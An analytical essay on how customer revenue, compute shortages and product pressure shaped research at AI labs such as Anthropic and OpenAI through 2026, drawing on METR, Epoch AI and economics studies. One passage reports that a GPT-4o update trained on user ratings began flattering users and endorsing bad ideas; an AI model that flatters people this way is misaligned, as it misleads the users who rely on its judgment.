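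The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task. Adjusting for the middle value, 1.83, reduces an eightfold rise in code to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Longer code probably can't explain the whole rise, because most code was already AI-written when output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Epoch AI, which estimated the effort saved on OpenAI's Codex software, warns that some AI-written code would not have been worth writing by hand, so the hours saved overstate the real gain.

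### From faster researchers to faster research

A lab whose researchers work 1.6 times faster doesn't make discoveries 1.6 times faster, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. A simple formula gives labour and compute equal weight:

research output = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If labour has a weight of 0.5 and compute is unchanged, a 1.6-fold gain in labour raises output about 1.26-fold (1.6^0.5). The result depends on the weights. Greenblatt has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, while METR's forecasting model uses about 0.21 for labour.

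| Gain in labour | Labour weight 0.21 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Greenblatt) | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| 2.5-fold (Kwa) | 1.21 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff on Mythos) | 1.34 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| Gain needed to double research output | 27-fold | 4-fold | 3.5-fold |

Todd converts the 1.6-fold gain in labour to a gain of about 1.2-fold in overall pace, which implies a labour weight of roughly 0.4. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain in labour would raise its overall pace less than twofold.

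How much each input matters may also change as AI improves. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), automating more of the coding brings diminishing returns because the additional experiments compete for the same chips. A lab with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips, but nobody knows how much useful research of that kind exists.

The formula can also be used to compare AI's help with the extra compute that customers' money buys. Kwa calculates that tripling compute, about a year's growth, raises research input 1.6-fold at Greenblatt's weights. Greenblatt's labour estimate gives a smaller rise, 1.29-fold, from all the help AI had provided by the spring of 2026.

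### The acceleration at Anthropic

By autumn 2026, AI agents seem to have been speeding up model development at Anthropic. METR's staff examined the company for eleven weeks between August and October, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of this increase in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

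Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, which research often lacks. Anthropic had reached a similar view. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, while the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two.

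Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that METR's finding implies a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). With equal weights in the formula, that would take a 2.9-fold gain in labour, a little above Kwa's estimate and below what Anthropic's staff reported. With METR's weight of 0.21, it would take a gain of more than twelvefold, far beyond what even Anthropic's staff reported, so either that weight is too low or AI caused less of the acceleration. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold and AI still accounts for 80 percent of it, equal weights give a labour gain of about 1.7-fold, close to Greenblatt's estimate from the spring. A gain of two- to threefold by the autumn of 2026 fits the evidence best, though the measurements behind it come mostly from one company.

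### Does revenue show how much work AI has automated?

Because productivity is so hard to measure, You and Bye refer readers to a model that uses revenue as a gauge instead. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses this model as one of three ways to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading lab would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

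The model relates the leading lab's annualized revenue, R, to its score on the capabilities index, E. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points:

R₂ = R₁ × 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 15)

The forecasters then guess how much the leading lab will be earning when it first has an automated coder. The formula converts that sum into an index score, and their wider model estimates when AI will reach it. The estimated date moves later if data-centre growth slows and earlier if AI speeds up research.

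The guess matters a great deal. The table starts from Anthropic's rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and uses two thresholds, chosen only for illustration.

| Revenue when AI can do all the coding | Wait if revenue grows tenfold a year | Wait at sixfold | Wait at threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion a year | 14 months | 18 months | 29 months |
| $10 trillion a year | 26 months | 33 months | 55 months |

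Accounting differences matter much less. Counting OpenAI's run rate as $70 billion instead of $50 billion would bring its date forward by only about two months, because the run rate is growing so fast.

The predicted growth matches recent sales poorly. The index was rising about 15 points a year in August, which should have raised revenue 78 percent a quarter. Anthropic's sales grew far faster than that in the first two quarters of 2026, and by only 47 percent in the third. Lifland and colleagues had already assumed slower growth of five- to sevenfold a year, or 50 to 63 percent a quarter, and the third quarter fell just short of that too. Price cuts and customer discounts explain part of the shortfall, and neither is evidence of how much of Anthropic's own programming AI was doing.

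A comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is less clear. An early grading quoted at the blog Second Thoughts put frontier lab revenue at 80 percent of the scenario's figure for that date, but the productivity gain from AI at only 17 percent. Revenue later passed the scenario's figure. This suggests customers were paying for a great deal that had little to do with automating research. Then METR found in the autumn that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue may have been an early sign of it, or the low productivity estimate may have been wrong. The August forecasts drew on revenue and two other measures, but even the most aggressive put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 percent. The forecasters now expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027.

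Revenue is also a misleading measure of automation whenever a lab keeps its best model to itself, and even a good fit between the two would not show that selling products causes automation. Lifland and colleagues give more weight to direct estimates of the coding gain, which is sensible even though those estimates are uncertain.

### What can a lab learn from its users?

A chat user may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, rephrase a question or give up. A programmer accepts or rejects an edit, and a long agent session may end with a working program. All of these could serve as training signals, but labs aren't allowed to train on most of what their business customers do. Since autumn 2025 Anthropic has asked people with personal accounts whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions, and it keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years. It doesn't ask this of customers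 on business plans or the API. OpenAI has similarly trained on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and has excluded business and API data by default.

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so it cannot train on most of the work its customers pay for unless they agree. OpenAI has far more personal conversations to train on. Anthropic overtook it in sales anyway, which suggests that a large stock of chats is not decisive.

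The clearest published gain comes from Cursor, a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 Cursor described how it trained its suggestion model on users' reactions. The model scored 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing, so a suggestion raised its expected score only when the chance of acceptance was above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so they accepted about as many as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. That makes a better product, but it is weak evidence that such data make a model more capable in general.

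Research on training models with chat logs has found limited gains. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on what users wrote when they were dissatisfied with an answer. This helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones, and how useful the feedback was depended heavily on the quality of the user's original request.

Training on user approval can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using training signals that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The model began flattering people and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that the new signals had weakened an existing signal that had been holding flattery in check. People tend to reward agreement, so a lab that trains on ratings needs another standard to correct for that bias.

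Agent sessions are probably more useful than ratings, because a program either passes its tests or fails, whatever the user thinks of it. Labs publish little about what they gain from these sessions. They can also get similar material by paying programmers to write tasks or by having models practise on software with automatic tests. Even without training on a customer's work, a lab can learn which kinds of task its agent fails at and build practice tasks of those kinds. The AI Futures Project doesn't estimate the effect of data separately and assumes that data improves in step with methods. Lifland suspects that shortages of good data would make progress slightly slower than the project's model predicts.

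### Would a lab without customers have the same tools?

A lab that worked on language models would probably have built coding agents even without paying customers, because its own programmers would have wanted them. Google was giving its engineers an AI tool that completed lines of code before ChatGPT existed. In 2022 it reported a comparison of more than 10,000 employees, in which those with the tool spent 6 percent less time between one build or test of their code and the next. Claude Code began as a tool for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

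A lab that pursued general systems through agents trained in games or simulated worlds would have had no obvious reason to end up with a programming assistant, and would have depended on human programmers for longer. The labour that labs save by using programming assistants therefore comes mainly from their choice of language models. Customers contribute indirectly, by paying for the compute that makes the models good and by giving labs a reason to put programming ahead of other skills.

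The productivity gains from coding agents came late, so they raise the value of future revenue more than that of past revenue. As recently as September 2025, the heaviest Claude Code users at Anthropic reported only a 1.25-fold rise in productivity, so coding agents can't have added much to the head start that sales gave frontier labs between 2023 and 2025. From 2026 on, revenue spent on a better model also speeds up research on the next one.

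## Does serving customers take computing power away from research?

A chip that is serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. The customer's payment helps pay for more chips, but until those arrive, a lab has to divide its existing chips between customers and research. Anthropic holds daily meetings to do this, according to Podcast Alpha's *Anthropic is Winning*, which draws on an interview with the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao.

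Some chips are easier to reassign than others. Cloud companies run Claude for their own customers on machines that Anthropic pays for but may not control. Epoch AI estimates that these machines made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Other chips can switch between serving customers and research over the course of a day, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' busiest hours. If a lab needs all its serving chips for six busy hours a day and half of them for the other eighteen, research can use 37.5 percent of those chips' time. Small experiments fit into these gaps more easily than a training run that needs thousands of chips for months.

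### How a lab would divide its chips if it knew the demand

A lab can get better answers by using more compute to train a model or more compute to produce each answer, for example by generating several and keeping the best. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that because compute for one can replace compute for the other, the two amounts should be about equal.

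Let T be the compute used to train a model, I the compute used per query, and N the number of queries it will answer. Suppose capability depends on the product of T and I, and the lab wants a level K, so that TI = K. The compute per query is then K ÷ T, and the total bill is:

T + NI = T + NK ÷ T

The slope of this total with respect to T is 1 − NK ÷ T². The total is smallest where the slope is zero, at T = √(NK). Serving then uses NK ÷ T, which is also √(NK). In Epoch AI's example, a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. If it instead uses 10 units for each, users notice no difference and the total falls from 101 units to 20.

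Labs can rarely trade training compute for serving compute at exactly one for one. If a lab must multiply training compute by 10^β to divide serving compute by 10^α, it minimizes total compute by using a share α ÷ (α + β) for training. Epoch AI's evidence on these exchange rates comes from a 2023 survey of techniques by Villalobos and Atkinson. For instance, training a small model on unusually large amounts of data can take up to 16 times the training compute and cut serving compute to a fifth. At that rate, the best training share is 37 percent. For generating many answers and checking them with little compute, it is 67 percent. The other techniques with figures fall in between, so neither training nor serving should use far more compute than the other.

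The formula can also show whether customers hurt research. With a fixed compute budget B, the best achievable K is B² ÷ 4N. If the number of queries quadruples on the same budget, K falls to a quarter of its original value. If the budget also quadruples, K rises to four times its original value. K stays the same when the budget grows with the square root of demand, so four times as many queries must bring in at least enough money to double the compute.

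The argument fails if a lab runs out of techniques for making its model cheaper to run. It then has nothing left to trade, and serving could take most of its chips. A lab must also choose T before it knows N, and a model that proves unexpectedly popular will cost far more to serve than to train. The derivation also covers only one model's training run, while labs use most of their research compute for experiments. OpenAI's 2024 inference bill of $1.8 billion was about 3.6 times the cost of its final training runs but only 36 percent of the cost of its research compute. The prediction that serving and training are similar in size holds loosely by either comparison, but exact equality would be a coincidence.

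### What the two labs did up to 2025

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, nearly three-quarters of it on research. In 2025 it spent $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that research and serving customers each took about half. Sacra estimates that serving customers cost $8.4 billion, which would leave $7.9 billion for research.

The $16.3 billion figure is a better basis than the $20 billion implied by Epoch AI's growth trend because it comes from reported spending. On that basis, a gross profit of $4.3 billion would have covered 54 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, compared with 36 percent using the trend.

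The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell even though the research budget grew by more than half, because serving costs grew almost fivefold. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its compute budget on research in 2025, a larger share than OpenAI was spending when the shortage began.

### The shortage of spring 2026

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter. In May, Amodei said the company could grow 80-fold that year, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes. Amodei had described tenfold growth as the optimistic case when he explained his orders for computing capacity.

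Customers noticed the shortage first. Anthropic began metering use more strictly from 8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, and suffered outages that drove some business customers to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. Some heavy users reached their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working days around the reset times. When Anthropic introduced the peak-hour caps, OpenAI said it would double its limits. But OpenAI was also short of chips. It set daily limits for Plus subscribers and dropped its Sora video model, partly to free compute.

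Sora's shutdown shows that AI products compete for chips with each other as well as with research. The chips that had made videos could go to better-paying customers or to research, and Sora was the easiest thing to give up because it was expensive to run and had modest sales.

Anthropic then rented Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre, Colossus 2, from its rival SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year, about twice its compute bill for 2025. If the deal covered only the 300,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, compared with the roughly $2 that labs had been paying. The true price is lower because the deal also includes chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is still paying a large premium. The new capacity let Anthropic raise its usage limits, according to *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute*.

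Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. Most of that was probably the SpaceX rental, since it costs $3.75 billion a quarter and either side can end it on ninety days' notice. According to the amended filing, which Rijo quotes, such compute costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If short-term chips cost twice as much as long-term ones, Anthropic paid a premium of $2.5 billion, more than four times its operating loss for the quarter.

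Anthropic's accounts don't separate research from serving, but they can be used to set a limit on how much research could have received. Serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, serving would have cost $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the entire compute bill, so the rate must have fallen well below 60 cents. The table shows how much would have been left for research at three lower rates.

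| Quarter of 2026 | Total compute ($bn) | Left for research if serving costs 20 cents per dollar of revenue | At 30 cents | At 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 9.9 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

At the 2025 rate, research had about $1.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. With serving at 30 cents, its budget barely grew in the first half of 2026, while sales rose more than fivefold. At 40 cents, it would have fallen by almost half in the second quarter. The 40-cent case fits badly with Rao's statement that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models and won't cut into it to serve customers better, as reported in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The digest infers that Anthropic imposed its usage limits to protect research. If so, customers bore much of the shortage,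 and research probably went several months with little growth. Short-term rentals eased the shortage for both in the third quarter, though research gained fewer chips than the table suggests because many of them cost more.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September that the public should be able to see how labs allocate compute. A lab's own agents also compete for chips. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

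### Why GPT-5 had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5

Customers can also take up a lab's time. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reconstructs OpenAI's decision from outside the company.

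Until September 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Then the techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a lab cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

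The saving doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get an even better one. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because post-training a larger model requires slower, more expensive experiments and practice tasks that OpenAI didn't yet have. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and some people had expected a GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

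OpenAI has not confirmed this account. gw suggests instead that the company spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, which would have made the smaller model a technical necessity. Both explanations could be true, because a lab that can't get a larger run to work has more reason to choose a smaller one when a deadline is near. A lab without customers would probably have moved towards post-training as well, since GPT-4.5 scored below o3, which cost much less to pretrain. Competition seems to have affected when OpenAI stopped and released a model more than which method it chose.

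GPT-5 is also poor evidence that products take computing power away from research. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion, and thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

The smaller run looks like a temporary exception. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and the gains available for little extra compute would run out soon afterwards. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI went on to triple its compute budget for 2026 and release its GPT-6 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining results, which is good evidence that the company returned to pretraining.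 The size of the runs can't be inferred from this improvement, because better data and methods also improve those results.

### When a customer pays for more than the chips they use

A lab with a gross margin of m earns 1 ÷ (1 − m) dollars for each dollar it spends on serving customers, which leaves m ÷ (1 − m) dollars for everything else. At OpenAI's 2025 margin of 33 percent, a dollar of serving left 49 cents. At Anthropic's 40 percent it left 67 cents, and at 70 percent it would leave $2.33. At margins above 50 percent, each chip that serves customers can pay for more than one research chip. Renting chips at twice the usual price can still be worthwhile, because a lab that normally spends 30 cents on serving per dollar of revenue would spend 60 cents and keep 40.

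The argument that customer revenue pays for more research computing assumes that the lab can turn the money into chips, which takes one to two years for a new data centre. Within a single quarter, a lab that can't rent more chips loses one for research each time it assigns one to customers. Free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's users, also take chips away from research.

The square-root test gives a rough idea of how Anthropic fared. From the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, its sales rose 5.6-fold and its compute spending 1.9-fold. If queries grew as fast as sales, compute had to grow 2.4-fold to hold capability steady, so Anthropic fell short. By the third quarter, sales were 8.3 times their late-2025 level and compute spending 3.3 times, just above the 2.9 it needed, though the price of short-term chips may have cancelled out that margin. The test is easier to pass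 if serving becomes more efficient, and harder if price cuts bring more queries per dollar of sales. On these figures, serving customers held research back in the spring of 2026, but the effect had mostly gone by the autumn.

AI agents that help with research could bring the conflict back. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive should expand its research compute in proportion. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, doubling the labour makes an extra research chip 1.46 times as valuable (2^0.55), until the lab doubles its research chips too. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, not the 80 percent that METR guessed, because added compute explains much of it. The calculation assumes that a lab can always get more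 chips at the same price, which Anthropic couldn't do in 2026. When chips are that scarce, a lab has to take some of its extra research chips from those serving customers.

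## Does selling products steer research towards some kinds of system and away from others?

After a lab sets aside chips for its customers, it still has to decide which research gets the rest. Revenue could lead it to favour certain kinds of language model, such as ones that write code, work for hours without supervision or cost little to run. It could also lead the lab to neglect approaches that nobody yet pays for. These include world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change, often from video, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release without forgetting what it knew before. Some researchers also want systems that can pick up a skill from very little data, as people often do.

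A lab could prefer code-writing models and still fund all of these, so evidence for the preference is not evidence of neglect.

### Larger markets draw more research

The best evidence that buyers influence the direction of research comes from medicine. A good drug creates its own sales, so a link between sales and research doesn't show which caused the other. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying the ageing of the baby boomers, which shrank the American market for drugs that young people take and expanded the market for drugs that middle-aged people take. These changes had nothing to do with science. They calculated a potential market for each kind of drug from the number and income of people at each age, then counted the new drugs that regulators approved.

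A 1 percent larger potential market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6 percent more drugs with a new active ingredient. The effect looks large because the potential market leaves out changes in how much people of a given age spend. In other data, a 1 percent rise in the potential market came with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

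Their model explains why this should happen. The firm with the best drug earns a profit of π billion dollars a year until someone discovers a better one. Each billion dollars of research yields δ discoveries on average, and r is the interest rate. Firms start new research until the expected reward only just covers the cost, which gives:

discoveries per year = δπ − r

research spending = π − r ÷ δ

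Both are zero wherever the formula gives a negative number. The table uses invented figures and an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Research direction | Leader's profit, π ($bn a year) | Discoveries per $1bn, δ | Research spending ($bn a year) | Discoveries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, large market | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Easier problem, half the market | 5 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
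| Easier problem, tiny market | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The hard problem attracts twice as much money as the easier problem with half its market, and both produce the same number of discoveries. Nobody works on the other easier problem, which has a tiny market, although a dollar spent there would produce as many discoveries as a dollar spent on the first easier one. If AI research works like this, the amount a lab spends on an approach reflects the approach's market more than its scientific promise.

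The effect is probably stronger in AI than in medicine. A heart drug doesn't treat cancer, but one language model can serve programmers, lawyers and students. All their payments reward the same line of research, and a specialised approach has to compete with the combined revenue.

Expected future markets can draw research away from what sells today. Acemoglu and Linn found that drug research responded to changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead. A lab that expects general AI systems to earn trillions of dollars has a reason to fund approaches that have no buyers today, if its leaders think those approaches will lead to such a system. No one has measured how strongly AI research follows sales, because AI has had no shift in demand like the aging of the baby boomers, which changed the market for drugs independently of scientific progress.

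### What customers favour within language models

Programming is the clearest example of demand and technical convenience steering research in the same direction. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can score, and software tests let a model practise millions of times without a human judge. Programmers also pay well for the resulting models.

Comparing mathematics with office work helps to separate the influence of paying customers from that of answers that are easy to check. Computers can check answers in mathematics, but it has few paying customers, while office work has many customers but its answers are harder to check. Labs have made great progress in mathematics, so they would probably have trained models on checkable problems even without customers.

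Sales seem to have led OpenAI to give more weight to code. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told employees that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards high-productivity uses and pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Simo had also called Anthropic's growing popularity a "wake-up call", according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, so a rival's success with customers was an openly stated reason for the change. Because Simo was responsible for products, these remarks are weaker evidence about research.

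Customers also pay more for agents that can work for a long time than for chats. This preference steers research less than it might seem to, because a general system would also need to complete long tasks.

The pressure to cut the cost of serving customers favours three well-known techniques:

- **Mixture-of-experts** models contain many separate parts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (its internal numbers) but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for any one token.
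- **Sparse attention** limits how much of the earlier text a model looks back at. Comparing every token with all the earlier ones takes about 5 billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. If each token looks at only 2,000 earlier ones, that falls to about 200 million.
- **Distillation** from a lab's own large model produces a smaller one that can handle most customers' requests cheaply.

By Epoch AI's formula for dividing compute between training and serving, a hundredfold increase in queries makes it worth using ten times as much compute on training and a tenth as much on each answer. Customers therefore push labs towards models that need less compute per answer. OpenAI's move from the costly GPT-4.5 to a smaller GPT-5 fits this pattern, although the company had other reasons for it.

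A lab without customers would also want models that are cheap to run. Reinforcement learning makes a model attempt the same problems many times, which costs as much per token as answering customers. Experiments and in-house agents also run models constantly. Sales strengthen this preference, but none of the three techniques obviously leads away from general systems.

### Research that pays off late

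Long projects can attract less investment even when their potential markets are large. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, studied this in cancer research. American regulators usually require a new cancer drug to help patients live longer before they approve it. A trial can show this quickly in very ill patients, but may take ten years or more in patients with early-stage cancer. Companies invest more in drugs with short trials than in drugs with long ones, as Williams explained in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*.

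This pattern alone doesn't prove neglect, because early cancers might be harder to treat, or patients might want drugs for deadly cancers more. Leukaemias and lymphomas provided a test. Regulators let companies judge drugs for these cancers by patients' blood counts, which predict survival years in advance, so trials for the milder forms don't take longer than trials for the deadly ones. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while among other cancers it improved mainly for the deadly ones. The paper estimates that the missing drugs would have been worth tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone.

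Only one of the two suggested causes applies well to AI. The other is that a drug patent starts running soon after the invention, so a long trial shortens the time the company can sell without competition. AI labs rely more on secrecy and speed, and a secret project doesn't use up a lab's lead before release.

The other cause, impatience, applies better to labs. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a lab that put its best researchers on a five-year project could lose many of its customers before the project finished. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* that labs have to look strong all the time to keep users and justify the cost of their chips. Very high pay adds to the problem because researchers who fear for their jobs choose projects that succeed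 quickly.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, play a similar role to blood counts. A lab can find out within hours whether a new training method makes a model better at writing code, but it may have to wait a year to find out whether a model keeps learning well over that time. The blood-count result suggests that a short test which reliably predicted the long-term result would give labs more reason to work on continual learning, even if the market stayed the same.

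### What a stock-market listing may change

Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's planned one give labs new shareholders to satisfy. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that listed their shares with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. Companies often list just after a breakthrough, so their research might have become less impressive even if they had stayed private. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index after each application, because a falling index led many companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

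A study of nearly 2,000 technology companies and 40,000 patents found that the quality of companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40 percent in the five years after the companies listed on the stock market (Andrews 2013, a Stanford summary). Inventors at newly listed companies were about 18 percent more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 percent. Quality fell more where the chief executive did not also chair the board, and so had less protection from investors. The companies also bought more technology from outside.

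*Going Public* (2015), a separate study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, predicts that listed companies will produce more innovations but fewer breakthroughs.

Patents measure labs' research poorly because labs keep much of their best work secret, and Anthropic listed too recently for anyone to know whether its research will change. Some of the pressure may come before a listing. Axios, for example, linked OpenAI's closure of Sora to a possible share sale. Bernstein's finding about purchases suggests that a cautious lab may leave risky ideas to start-ups and buy the ones that succeed. Neglected approaches would then still reach the largest labs, but later.

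### Do existing chips decide which ideas win?

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Researchers had worked out most of the important methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at the huge number of multiplications required. Neural networks succeeded in the 2010s, once researchers ran them on graphics chips designed for video games.

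Revenue from AI products can reinforce this advantage because it pays for chips to run language models, which gives chip designers a strong reason to suit their next chips to those models. Researchers working on an approach that needs a different kind of chip would have to make enough progress on poorly suited hardware to persuade someone to build better hardware. Networks that imitate the electrical pulses of brain cells are one such approach.

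But most world models and continual-learning systems are also neural networks that run on the same chips, so if labs neglect them, hardware is not the main reason. Hooker's argument rests on historical cases, not a controlled comparison, so it shows that good ideas can go unused for decades until the right machine exists, but not how often this happens.

### Has AI research narrowed?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger and colleagues, found that the variety of topics in AI research grew as neural networks spread to new uses, then stopped growing and perhaps began to shrink. This happened before chatbots earned much money. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities. They concentrated on language, computer vision, information retrieval and the hardware needed for larger systems, and worked less on health and ethics.

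Companies also came to dominate the most expensive work. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

Both studies used data from before ChatGPT, so chatbot sales can't have caused what they found. Older businesses such as search engines and social networks may have, because they had obvious uses for language, vision and information retrieval.

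*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found the same difference between companies and universities. It measured the range of topics with Shannon entropy, which is highest when papers are spread evenly across topics. Four topics with a quarter of the papers each score 2 bits, but if one topic has 85 percent and the others 5 percent each, the score falls to about 0.85. Academic papers scored higher than industry papers in every field of AI the study examined. This could mean that companies neglect some topics, or only that universities contain many small groups with different interests.

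*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured how similar scientific papers are by comparing the key terms in pairs of papers. Computer science papers have been growing more alike, which the study attributes to a long-running trend as the field concentrates on neural networks and generative AI. Mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. Health and life sciences papers also became more alike, especially after 2022, although few of those researchers were building chatbots, so research can narrow for reasons other than AI sales. Published papers also leave out research that labs keep secret, including much of their work on frontier models.

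### What labs cut or moved in 2025 and 2026

Decisions inside labs provide more direct evidence. Ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). OpenAI researchers apply to senior managers for computing credits, and several people said that those not working on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas properly. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests.

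Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that all of OpenAI's research used only about half of its compute in 2025. Unless research's share rose sharply in early 2026, Chen's statement can be true only if nearly all research counts as long-term, including work on the next ChatGPT model.

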